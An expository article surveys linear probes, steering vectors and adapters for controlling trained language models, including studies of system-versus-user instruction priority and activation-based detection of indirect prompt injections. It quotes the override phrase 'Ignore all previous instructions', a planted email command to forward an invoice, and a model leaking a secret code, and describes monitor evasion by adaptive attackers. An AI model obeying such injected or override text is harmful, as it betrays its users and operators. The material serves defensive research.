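# Linear probes and adapters for controlling behaviour in already-trained language models

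## How a probe, a steering vector and an adapter attach to a trained model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set during training and then mostly leave alone. To make a trained model behave differently in one respect, someone can write an instruction into the prompt or train the model further, which changes weights throughout the model. A third option, called a retrofit, is to keep the original weights and attach a small component. This may be a probe, which is a small classifier that computes a score from the numbers the model computes as it runs. It may also be a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers that engineers add to those numbers, or an adapter, which is a small set of extra trained weights. A gate is a rule that switches a steering vector or an adapter on or off according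 to a probe's score.

Much of the appeal of probes is their low cost. A model already computes its internal numbers to answer, so scoring them costs very little, whereas monitoring the model with a second language model could double the cost, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Developers would like this kind of cheap control over many things, including which of two conflicting instructions takes priority, how certain the model is of an answer, and how formally it writes.

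### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Neither block overwrites the list. Each computes a correction of the same length, and the model adds it on, so that over a whole layer ℓ

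r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ)

where r is the running total and Δ is what the layer contributes. Engineers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix (the "unembedding") turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token from those scores.

Gemma 2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and represents each token at each layer as a list of 2,304 numbers, called an activation and written h below. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 2,600 activations, and a retrofit can attach to any of them. The residual stream is usually a better place to attach than the raw outputs of the attention blocks. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared the two by training probes on 25 models. In the middle layers, the probes identified a word's base form with 60 to 90% accuracy from the residual stream,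 but only 20 to 40% from the attention outputs.

### Why a property might lie along a line

Researchers once looked for meaning in single entries of the list of activations. A more general idea is that a property corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of all the entries. This idea goes back at least to the word vectors of 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", so roughly the same direction separated the male word from the female one in both pairs. The linear representation hypothesis holds that every feature a network represents is a direction in activation space. If this is true of some property, a retrofit is easy to build, because a weighted sum of the activations can measure the property and adding a vector along its direction can change it.

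The architecture of transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, gives a reason to expect such structure. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) observe that transformers pass information along through linear maps, including the unembedding. They prove that any feature a linear map can recover must sit in the same subspace in every context. The theorem assumes linear recovery, so it does not show that a given property can be recovered linearly. Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output with a small non-linear network. That network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some training runs the model's representations of the numbers happened to form a circle, and in exactly those runs the linear probe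 also worked.

The linear representation hypothesis remains unproven and loosely stated. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers in 2025 that use the term, many of which use the idea to justify their methods without testing it. The strong version, that all features are directions, is false. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction can't capture, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do arithmetic on days and months. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) has since questioned that interpretation of the circle, because activations that lie between two weekdays may just be weekdays shifted by their context. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute,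 since any counterexample can be counted among the features that aren't.

Results also depend heavily on how the researcher defines the feature. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, probes that had to distinguish black stones from white were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes that distinguished "mine" from "yours" reached 99%. Frequency in the training data matters too. Models tend to represent the relation between a country and its capital linearly, but not the one between a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a named model, layer, feature and dataset, which is a sensible rule for retrofits as well.

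One more idea makes the picture workable. A model seems to track far more features than it has numbers per token. The superposition hypothesis explains this by directions that are almost at right angles, so that features interfere only slightly. High-dimensional space has plenty of room for them: two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine of around 0.02, where 0 is a right angle. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features that fit, and that a linear probe can still read out, grows exponentially with the number of neurons. On this view an activation is a sum

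h ≈ b + x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …

in which the d's are feature directions, and most of the amounts x are zero for any one token.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns this decomposition without labels. It turns h into a long list of amounts, one for each feature, and rebuilds h from them. Training penalizes both inaccurate rebuilding and the use of many features at once. The best-known result is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge; turning it up made the model write about the bridge. A single feature can serve as a ready-made probe, and its direction can serve as a steering vector.

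### Reading: the probe

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w·h is the sum of the activation's entries, each multiplied by its own weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Since a text has many tokens, the probe's designer must also choose which activation to score. Common choices are the last token's activation, the average over all tokens, or a learned weighted average. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that averaging did better than using the last token on one collection of datasets and worse on another.

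The only hard part is finding w. In a set of labelled examples, μ₁ is the average activation of those that have the property, and μ₀ is the average activation of the rest.

The simplest choice is the difference of the class means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀. It does not depend on how widely the examples in each class scatter around their mean.

A second choice, w = Σ⁻¹δ, corrects for the scatter. Here Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes, a table of how the entries vary and vary together. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, and it turns w away from directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. With thousands of entries and fewer examples, Σ has no inverse, so in practice one uses (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, where I is the identity matrix and a larger λ brings the result closer to the plain difference. The correction can make a probe much better at reading. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing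 and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried the whole range of λ on truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The best corrected directions reached 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference, but the best probe was never the best direction to steer with.

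Logistic regression, the third choice, has no closed-form solution, so a program adjusts w and b step by step until the scores p fit the labels as well as possible. If a linear boundary can separate the examples completely and the weights are not regularized, the learned boundary approaches the one with the widest margin.

### Changing: steering vectors, adapters and gates

Additive steering replaces h by

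h′ = h + αv

at one or more layers while the model runs. The direction v is fixed and α sets the strength. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, give a clean case from Gemma 2-2B. Asked for data in JSON format, the model wrapped its answer in code-block marks every time. The researchers, who work at the company Alomana, added a direction at layers 20 to 25. Below a strength of 2.5 nothing happened, and above 3.5 the marks disappeared from every answer, although the edit amounted to 0.6% of the activation's length. Such thresholds make α awkward to set. A large α also disturbs text that has nothing to do with the target, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions only at strengths that change the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences by the same amount.

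Projection steering removes whatever an activation has along a direction:

h′ = h − (v·h)v, with v scaled to length 1

A variant adds back a chosen amount c·v, so that every input ends up with the same value along v. For a property with two classes, EleutherAI's *diff in means* cites a proof that neutralising the single direction δ is necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear probe could learn about the property. Later layers may still recover the property non-linearly.

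A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, changes a weight matrix W inside the model to W + BA. If W is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, where r is small. For d = 2,304 and r = 8, W holds 5.3 million numbers and the adapter holds 36,864, about 0.7% as many. Training changes only B and A, and learns them together. For an input x, the adapted matrix returns Wx + B(Ax). Each row of A computes a weighted sum of the entries of x, as a probe does, and each column of B is a direction added to the output in proportion to the corresponding sum. A steering vector instead adds the same αv for every input.

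A gate makes steering depend on the input in a cruder way:

h′ = h + αv if σ(w·h + b) > τ, and h′ = h otherwise

The threshold τ sets how high the score must be to trigger the gate. The score may come from a different layer than the one being edited. A gate can also trigger something other than steering, such as a refusal or a closer check. A cascade has two thresholds. It passes inputs that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a slower model that uses more compute.

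### Two directions that separate the same points

Using a probe's direction w as the steering vector v can go wrong. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) illustrates this with true and false statements. The small example here uses formality instead.

Suppose an activation h has two entries and depends on two properties of a sentence, its formality a and its length s. Formality acts along (1, 0) and length along (1, 1), so h = a(1, 0) + s(1, 1). Formal sentences have a = 2 and informal ones have a = −2. Both kinds include short (s = −1), medium (s = 0) and long (s = 1) sentences.

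| Sentence | h | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, short | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| Formal, medium | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Formal, long | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| Informal, short | (−3, −1) | −3 | −2 |
| Informal, medium | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| Informal, long | (−1, 1) | −1 | −2 |

With a threshold of zero, both directions classify all six sentences correctly and have an AUROC of 1. The first direction is the difference of the class means, (4, 0), scaled down. The second is the direction that the covariance correction gives for small λ, and unregularised logistic regression also tends towards it. The second makes a cleaner probe because length cancels out of its score.

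Suppose we steer the medium informal sentence, which is at (−2, 0). Adding 4 × (1, 0) moves it to (2, 0), the position of the medium formal sentence. Adding 2 × (1, −1) moves it to (0, −2) instead. The second probe gives that point a score of 2, the same as any formal sentence, so a team that judged the edit by that probe would report success. But at (0, −2), a = 2 and s = −2, so the edit has raised formality by the right amount and also pushed length to twice the value of the shortest sentence in the data. No sentence in the table is close to that point, and we don't know what later layers would do with it.

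The second edit can even move what later layers read in the wrong direction. Suppose they respond to the first entry plus twice the second, a reading that is affected by length but still predicts the label better than guessing. The first edit moves that reading from −2 to 2, while the second moves it from −2 to −4. EleutherAI's post proves that adding δ pushes any linear reading the later layers act on in the right direction, provided the reading predicts the labels better than a constant guess, and that no other direction has this guarantee.

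Brain researchers had the same problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder trained on brain recordings gives weight to places that carry no relevant signal, to cancel noise they share with other places. The usual remedy is to multiply the decoder's weights by the covariance of the recordings. For the probe (1, −1) and the six points in the table, this gives (4, 0), the difference of the means.

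*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) attributes this problem to a probe and a displacement being different kinds of object. Both are stored as a list of d numbers, but they transform differently when the units change. If the scale of the second entry doubles, every h = (x, y) becomes (x, 2y) and the displacement (2, −2) becomes (2, −4), while the probe (1, −1) has to become (1, −½) to give the same scores as before. The two no longer point the same way, so their original alignment depended on the units in use.

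Real models have more dimensions, which leaves more room for this. Galeone and colleagues built two directions that distinguish questions about invented places ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") from questions about real ones, each with an AUROC of about 1, and found them 83° apart. Adding one of them, a difference of class means, made Gemma invent answers more often. This result does not contradict the theorem, but it suggests that Gemma's refusals do not depend on the kind of reading the theorem assumes.

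### The three signals and how to score them

The signal for instruction priority is which of two conflicting instructions the model should follow, given who issued each. For example, a company might set up a chatbot to answer only in French when a user asks for English, or a web page that the model is summarising might contain a command. Labels are easy to produce because whoever builds the test prompts knows where every sentence came from.

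Certainty can mean either a correctness signal, which is information in the activations about whether the model's answer is right, or expressed confidence, which is how sure the model says or implies it is. A model can have a correctness signal and still state a wrong answer firmly. Many retrofits aim to connect the two, for instance by making the model abstain ("I don't know") when the signal is weak. The labels used to find the signal have to come from the model's own answers, so a new model needs new labels.

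Register is the level of formality and tone of a text. People disagree about borderline cases, and register scores usually come from human ratings or from another classifier that has its own biases.

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases without setting a threshold, but a gate needs a threshold, τ. At a fixed τ, the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases the detector flags, and the miss rate is the share of target cases it fails to flag. If 100 of 10,000 requests are targets, a detector with a 5% false positive rate and a 10% miss rate catches 90 targets and flags 495 harmless requests, so about 15% of its flags are correct. A detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate on the same requests. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 50% for that detector and 92.5% for the first.

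To compute calibration error, answers are grouped by the model's stated confidence. The error is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and the share of its answers that are right, weighted by group size. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of 30 points. A model can rank its right answers above its wrong ones and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if half of its answers are right, and it assigns 99% confidence to those and 98% to the wrong ones, its AUROC is a perfect 1 but its calibration error is nearly 50 points.

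### What a retrofit claims

Anyone who presents a gated retrofit as a working control makes five separate claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

1. The signal can be read. Some w and b separate the cases on examples that played no part in the fitting, in a stated model at a stated layer.

2. The reading is of that signal and not of a correlate. TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, shows how this fails. In *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) a logistic regression told its true answers from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.731, apparently because the true answers are longer and more hedged. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a mean-difference probe that separated true statements from false ones well, and then gave confident scores to statements that were neither.

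3. Changing the signal changes behaviour. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use: a probe can show that information is present, but only an intervention can show that the model's output depends on it.

4. The gated system beats simpler means. The rivals are a sentence in the prompt, ordinary further training, and measures that need no access to activations. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, set their certainty probe against the entropy of the first answer token, a number that says how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

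5. All this holds on new inputs. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B the true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along the opposite one. A probe fitted to the first kind would get the second kind backwards. In the 70-billion-parameter version of the same model the two line up.

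## Instruction priority: predicting and changing whether system or user wins

A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's messages. If the system prompt requires every answer to be in JSON and a user asks for plain prose, the model cannot satisfy both. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, a rule under which the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text returned by tools such as a search engine. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this rule that starts with all possible answers and works down the ranks. At each rank, it keeps only the answers that satisfy that rank's instructions, unless none would remain, in which case it ignores the conflicting instructions.

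Models often break this rule. Researchers measure how often with benchmarks such as IHEval, which covers single questions, longer conversations and safety cases. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes a newer benchmark with up to 12 priority ranks. A retrofit could enforce the rule if a model's activations predict whether it will follow the system or the user, and if changing those activations changes which one it follows. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues tested both conditions in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026).

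### 41 conflicts and eight models

Each of the 41 conflicts pairs two instructions that no answer can satisfy together, such as starting with "Hello" and starting with "Greetings". Other conflicts concern the answer's language, tense, tone or layout. For each conflict, a short program called a verifier checks which instruction the answer obeyed. These checks are hard to get right, and the team rewrote 19 of the 41 verifiers after an audit.

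Every conflict runs in four conditions:

- A: the instruction is in the system prompt, and the user only sets a task.
- B: the instruction is in the user's message, and there is no system prompt.
- C: the system prompt contains one instruction and the user's message contains the opposite one.
- D: both instructions are in the user's message.

In conditions A and B, all eight models obeyed the instructions at least 94% of the time, so the instructions are easy to follow. In condition C, the share of answers that obeyed the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96% across models.

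Condition D is the same-channel control, with both instructions in one message. The user's message always comes after the system prompt, so a model that doesn't follow the system prompt might just be following whichever instruction comes last. That tendency would also appear in D. To measure the effect of the system slot itself, the team therefore took the rate at which a model follows the system prompt in C and subtracted the rate at which it follows the first instruction in D.

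Gemma-4-31B (+0.45), gpt-oss-20b (+0.20) and Gemma-4-E4B (+0.19) obeyed an instruction more often when it came from the system prompt. Qwen2.5-7B (−0.15), Llama-3.3-70B (−0.26) and Llama-3.1-8B (−0.29) obeyed it less often. It made almost no difference for Gemma-4-E2B (−0.03) and Gemma-3-27B (+0.02). The Gemma-3-27B result is unsurprising because that model's chat format has no system slot and pastes the system prompt into the user's message.

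The team also tested five phrasings each for the system prompt and the user message. A system prompt that claimed absolute priority raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points but barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's. When the user wrote "Ignore all previous instructions", compliance fell to 2% or less in both Llama models. Firmer wording therefore fails for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, which leaves room for a retrofit to improve compliance.

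### Predicting the winner

The team fitted three kinds of probe to Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, using balanced sets of cases. At its best layer, the difference of class means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the covariance-corrected direction.

These numbers should be compared with the accuracy a probe could reach by detecting only the topic of the conflict, rather than with the 0.50 that guessing gives. If the system prompt wins 90% of the conflicts about lists and 10% of those about JSON, a probe that detects only the topic will be right 90% of the time without finding any trace of how the model settles conflicts. The team also tested probes on shuffled labels, where they scored 0.494 to 0.498, but this test can't rule out topic detection because shuffling also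 destroys the link between topic and outcome.

So the team trained a baseline classifier on only the identity of the conflict, the two phrasings, and which instruction went to which side, without any activations. It reached 0.80. The covariance-corrected probe scored 17 points higher, logistic regression 12 points higher, and the difference of means one point higher.

Even 0.80 is probably too low a baseline. The classifier adds separate effects for the conflict and its direction (which side asks for what), so it can't represent an effect of direction that differs between conflicts. If Llama wrote plain English whenever either side asked for it, the system would win every JSON conflict in which it asked for plain English and lose every one in which it asked for JSON. The classifier's effect for that conflict would reflect only that the system wins half the time, whereas a probe that detects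 "the system prompt mentions JSON" would predict every outcome correctly. Some of the 17 points may come from fixed preferences like this, and a classifier with a separate entry for each conflict in each direction would show how many.

The result holds up on two other models, with reservations. The best probe reached 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.93 on gpt-oss-20b, where the metadata classifier reached 0.75 and 0.77. However, Qwen's best score isn't a prediction, because it came from the last token of the finished answer, when the activations can reflect what the model has already written. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also fitted probes on one category of conflict and tested them on the others. Accuracy averaged 0.50 on Qwen and 0.56 on gpt-oss, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within the same category. A gate that relied on such a probe would be close to useless on kinds of conflict its designers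 hadn't anticipated.

The three fitting methods also find very different directions. On Llama, the average cosine between the difference of means and the covariance-corrected direction was 0.022, compared with about 0.012 expected for two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions. This comparison doesn't show which of the directions, if any, the model uses when system and user instructions conflict.

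### Changing the winner

To find out, the team steered Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings". They tested each conflict both ways round, which made eight cells of 96 answers each, or 768 answers per setting. To get the most successful direction, they fitted a separate logistic regression to each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four resulting directions with equal weight, and scaled the average to length 1.

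| Direction added | Strength α | Share of intact answers that obey the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.132 |
| One conflict's direction alone | 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Mean of the four | 5 | 0.395 |
| Mean of the four | 7 | 0.530 |
| Covariance-corrected direction | best result | 0.156 |

The covariance-corrected direction separated the two outcomes best, but it hardly steered the model and also caused refusals and repetition. This fits the formality example in the previous section, where the better probe was the worse steering direction. A single logistic regression fitted to all four conflicts also did poorly, although it pointed nearly the same way as the mean. Unfortunately, the comparison omits the plain difference of means, the direction for which EleutherAI's theorem gives a guarantee.

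The verifiers check surface features, so broken answers can pass. An answer that just repeats one word contains no JSON, so it may pass as plain English, and it contains no past-tense verbs, so it may pass as present tense. In one setting, the raw compliance score was 0.276, twice the unsteered rate, but 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops. The team therefore used a set of rules to label each answer as genuine or broken, and the scores give the share of genuine answers that obeyed the system.

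This is a clear improvement, but the ratio doesn't show how many answers the filter removes. If steering ruined 700 of the 768 answers and 40 of the other 68 obeyed the system, the score would still be 0.59. Papers should always report the share of answers that survived alongside the score. The verifier can also count fluent nonsense as obedience. When the system prompt required the present tense and the user asked for ways to save money in the past tense, the steered model began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money". This sentence is in the future tense and doesn't help the user, but the verifier counted it as obeying the system because it found no past-tense verbs.

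Six of the eight cells rose above 0.65. The other two stayed near the minimum: JSON from the system against plain English from the user, and past tense from the system against present tense from the user. In both, the system instruction was unusual and the user instruction matched how the model ordinarily writes. When the instructions were swapped, the scores reached 0.85 and 0.95. So for JSON and tense, the vector may only be suppressing the unusual request, whoever makes it. Suppression alone doesn't explain the results for lists and greetings, where scores rose whichever way the instructions were assigned. But the vector would not have helped a developer whose software needs JSON, which is the paper's opening example.

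The team fitted the directions on all four conflicts and tested their mean on the same four, so the rise to 0.530 does not show whether the mean would work on a fifth. A leave-one-out test, which averages three directions and steers the remaining conflict, would have taken little extra work. If the four directions are roughly at right angles, their rescaled mean contains each at half strength, and each could be affecting only its own conflict. The weak results for single directions would fit this explanation if each moved little beyond its own conflict, though the JSON direction, at 0.113, did not beat the unsteered model.

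### Is there one direction for priority?

A retrofit for instruction priority would be much more useful if a single direction represented "the higher rank wins", whatever the instructions are about. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked for something close to this in the same Llama model. The 120,000 prompts include conflicts between system and user instructions, as well as three kinds of conflict in which both instructions are in the user's message and one has more social weight: a chief executive against an intern, the journal *Nature* against a personal blog, and a majority against a minority. If Llama represented authority in general, probes for all four kinds of conflict should point in similar directions.

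The system-user probe was less similar to the three social probes (cosines of −0.02 to 0.03) than they were to each other (0.10 to 0.13). Behaviour also differed. Zeng measured how much each instruction pushed the model towards its first word. The favoured side had at least as much influence as its rival in 71% of the majority-minority prompts, but in only 6.5% of the system-user prompts.

Zeng then tried to transfer the stronger signal by subtracting the average activation on system-user conflicts from the average on majority-minority conflicts and adding the difference to system-user prompts. The test used one question, about the capital of China, with one side demanding at most 5 words and the other at least 30. Steering shortened the answer whichever side wanted it short. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction following regardless of role. But the test used only one question, and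 a random vector had similar effects in one of the two arrangements, so the steering vector could equally be one that shortens answers.

A broader candidate is a direction for whether a model follows an instruction at all, even when no other instruction conflicts with it. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, gave four models five types of instruction, such as including certain keywords or ending with a set phrase, each combined with the same 100 tasks. Probes on the activations just before the answer predicted whether the model would follow the instruction on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88. On new types of instruction, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.56, and training on 25 types instead of five did not help.

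The same objection applies to the higher figures. All five types appear in both training and test data, and models fail some types more than others, so a probe can gain accuracy by detecting the type. Phi-3-mini, which had the AUROC of 0.88, obeyed every prompt about keyword frequency, so detecting that type would be enough to predict a fifth of its results. Steering along the probe's direction raised success rates by 2 to 6 points, for example from 0.58 to 0.64 on Mistral 7B, while random directions lowered them. Heo and colleagues fitted this direction on the full dataset, including the prompts they steered, and report that keeping training and test prompts separate gave slightly worse results.

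To test for a general direction, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, trained one probe for each of nine tasks, from word counts to formality, and one general probe on all nine together. In Llama-3.1-8B the general probe averaged 0.72, which beat only the single-task probes for topic and sentiment. Probes transferred poorly except between a few related tasks. When the researchers erased from the activations the information that the general probe uses, most single-task probes lost little accuracy, so those probes weren't relying on it.

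The same paper reports that nothing is readable before the answer begins, which seems to contradict both Heo and colleagues and the 0.97 on Llama. The likely explanation is that the researchers supplied ready-made answers instead of letting each model write its own. They took the wrong answers from other prompts, so the same kind of prompt came with right and wrong answers equally often. Before the answer starts, the activations depend only on the prompt and contain no information about which answer the researchers will paste in. An accuracy of 0.5 at that point is therefore a result of how the dataset was built and doesn't show that models do no planning.

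One result does favour a shared direction. *One Skill Takes Over* (2026) studies agents whose prompts contain two conflicting "skills" (files of instructions for a particular kind of job). For each job, the researchers computed a direction from the other 15 jobs, as the difference between cases where the first-listed skill won and cases where the second did. Adding this direction flipped the winner in 38 to 49% of cases on three models, so it worked on conflicts that were not used to compute it. However, the direction contrasts positions in a list, which is very different from contrasting levels of authority. On unseen pairs of skills, the probe did not demonstrably beat always guessing that the first-listed skill would win, although 16 pairs is a weak test.

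On this evidence, these models probably don't have a single direction that represents instruction priority across different kinds of conflict. A probe or adapter would need examples of each kind of conflict it is meant to handle, and a developer who can list those conflicts in advance can often write ordinary code to check for them.

### What the alternatives cost

Steering needs access to the activations and some labelled conflicts, and adding the vector takes almost no computation at run time. The obvious alternative is a better prompt. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) compares a prompt with three kinds of training on Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt tells the model to think about how the system and user instructions relate and to follow the system's when they conflict.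 The table gives scores on IHEval's conflicts and on two tests of general ability, MMLU for knowledge and MATH-500 for mathematics.

| Qwen3-8B | Conflicts | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 34.8% | 81.0% | 92.8% |
| Plus the prompt | 46.5% | 80.9% | 93.4% |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 63.5% | 80.6% | 94.2% |
| Plus a LoRA adapter | 66.4% | 78.3% | 85.8% |
| Plus full fine-tuning | 65.3% | 67.9% | 75.8% |

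The LoRA adapter, which counts as a retrofit, handled conflicts best but lowered the mathematics score by nearly 8 points. It was trained on 60,000 worked answers from a larger model. Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards answers that obey the system prompt, needed 7,192 prompts and did not visibly reduce general ability, though the model uses extra tokens to reason about its instructions. The reinforcement learning results also carried over to new situations far better than those of the probes. The training data contained only single questions, but on longer conversations the conflict score rose from 40.6% to 84.5%.

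These methods have less room to improve newer models. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the prompt alone raised the conflict score from 71.1% to 91.0%, and reinforcement learning added 1.5 points.

Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to GPT-5-Mini, using a second model to write new attacks against each version during training. The model's score on conflicts between system and user rose from 0.84 to 0.95, and it resisted 88.2% of attacks by human testers, up from 63.8%. It became slightly worse at ordinary chat. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score for how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. This kind of training can also teach a model to refuse whenever a request contains a word like "password", so the dataset includes harmless requests for which a refusal counts as a failure.

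Other designs mark the priority of each piece of text in the model's input. Instructional segment embedding, by Wu and colleagues, adds a vector to each token according to whether the text came from the system, the user or elsewhere. ASIDE addresses the related problem of commands hidden in outside text by rotating the vectors of tokens that the model should treat as data. A user can't forge these marks by typing "the system instructions have been updated". These designs require further training, because an already-trained model hasn't learned what the marks mean.

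Another option is to leave the weights and activations alone and have the model check itself. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later asked it for French. With one exchange in between, it kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight exchanges it never did. This model gained the most from the system slot in the single-question tests above, so results on single questions may be a poor guide to long conversations. But when asked directly whether the instructions conflicted, the model was almost always right, even after eight exchanges.

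They built two monitors on this. One runs alongside the main answer and restarts that answer with a warning if it finds a conflict, which adds 17% to the median response time on ordinary requests. The other checks the draft and has the model rewrite it if necessary, which adds 48%. The slower monitor catches a kind of failure that probes on the prompt are poorly suited to detecting. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then included the code in a summary of the system prompt. On conflicts about rules such as word counts and letter case, the slower monitor removed 81 to 99% of the failures across three models. The monitors were less effective against attackers who adapted their messages to the model's replies. On GPT-5.3, the faster monitor reduced these attackers' success by 45% and the slower one by 30%.

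## Instruction source: detecting commands inside outside text

Instructions from a system prompt or a user have some authority over a model, but instructions in a web page or an email have none. Suppose an agent (a language model that can use tools such as a browser or a mailbox) is summarising a user's inbox, and one email contains the sentence "forward the latest invoice to this address". The agent may report that sentence, but it should not act on it. Security researchers call such a planted command an indirect prompt injection. Users may never learn that one succeeded, because they tend to see only the agent's final response, as *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* points out.

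The software around the agent tracks which text came from outside and marks each part of the prompt with role tags, special tokens that label the part as system, user, tool output and so on. But the model processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in its architecture prevents it from treating tool output as a request. A component added after training could read the model's activations and block or quarantine suspicious text before the agent acts.

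The designer first has to decide whether the retrofit should detect presence, recognition or obedience. Presence means the outside text contains a command. Recognition means the model registers the command as an attack, either in its activations or in its written reasoning. Obedience means the model carries out the command. The three do not always occur together. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tracked planted text through 950 runs of agents built on five models. Every run exposed the model to the text, and the models differed only in what happened afterwards.

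### Activations before and after the outside text

An early detector from Microsoft compares the model's state before and after it reads the outside text. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, run the model once on the user's task alone and once on the task followed by the text. Both times they add a request to list the instructions the model is about to carry out, and they record the activation h of the last token before the model writes anything. The detector uses the difference:

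Δ = h(task + outside text) − h(task)

Users can ask for almost anything, and the subtraction removes much of what their request contributes to the activation, leaving the difference Δ. A logistic regression, trained on one layer at a time, then learns to distinguish the Δ of clean texts from the Δ of texts that contain a command. The extra request may not be needed, since detection worked as well without it in a smaller test on Mistral 7B.

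The team made the training examples by inserting harmless instructions, such as trivia questions, into paragraphs taken mostly from Wikipedia. The test set contained kinds of instruction absent from the training data, including coding tasks, malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules). At the best layer, the probe's AUROC was between 0.994 and 0.999 on all six models, which ranged from 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. At the first layer, it was 0.62 to 0.83.

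A probe could reach such scores by detecting any question in the text, whether or not it is addressed to the model. To check this, the team put the same questions into both classes. The poisoned paragraphs included a request for the model to answer them, while the clean ones worked them into the prose ("you may be wondering…"). On Phi-3 3.8B, the AUROC fell to 0.618 at layer 0 and 0.577 at layer 7, but stayed at 0.989 or above from layer 15 onwards. The deeper layers therefore distinguish a command to answer a question from a mention of the question, at least for the one command phrasing tested.

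The scores were lower on a private collection of about 13,000 harder examples, with longer documents, several languages, code and subtler phrasing. The probe on Phi-3 14B dropped from 0.996 to 0.934, below the 0.959 of a commercial classifier that doesn't use the model's activations but had been trained on data similar to this collection. The probe reached 0.989 after retraining on such data, so much of the gap between the two detectors came from their training examples.

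This detector mainly tracks whether outside text contains a command, rather than whether the model obeys it. The team also built a second version, in which a small network measures the distance between the two states. They found similar distances for commands the model obeyed and commands it didn't. They consider this an advantage, because a command in outside text is a security problem whether or not it works.

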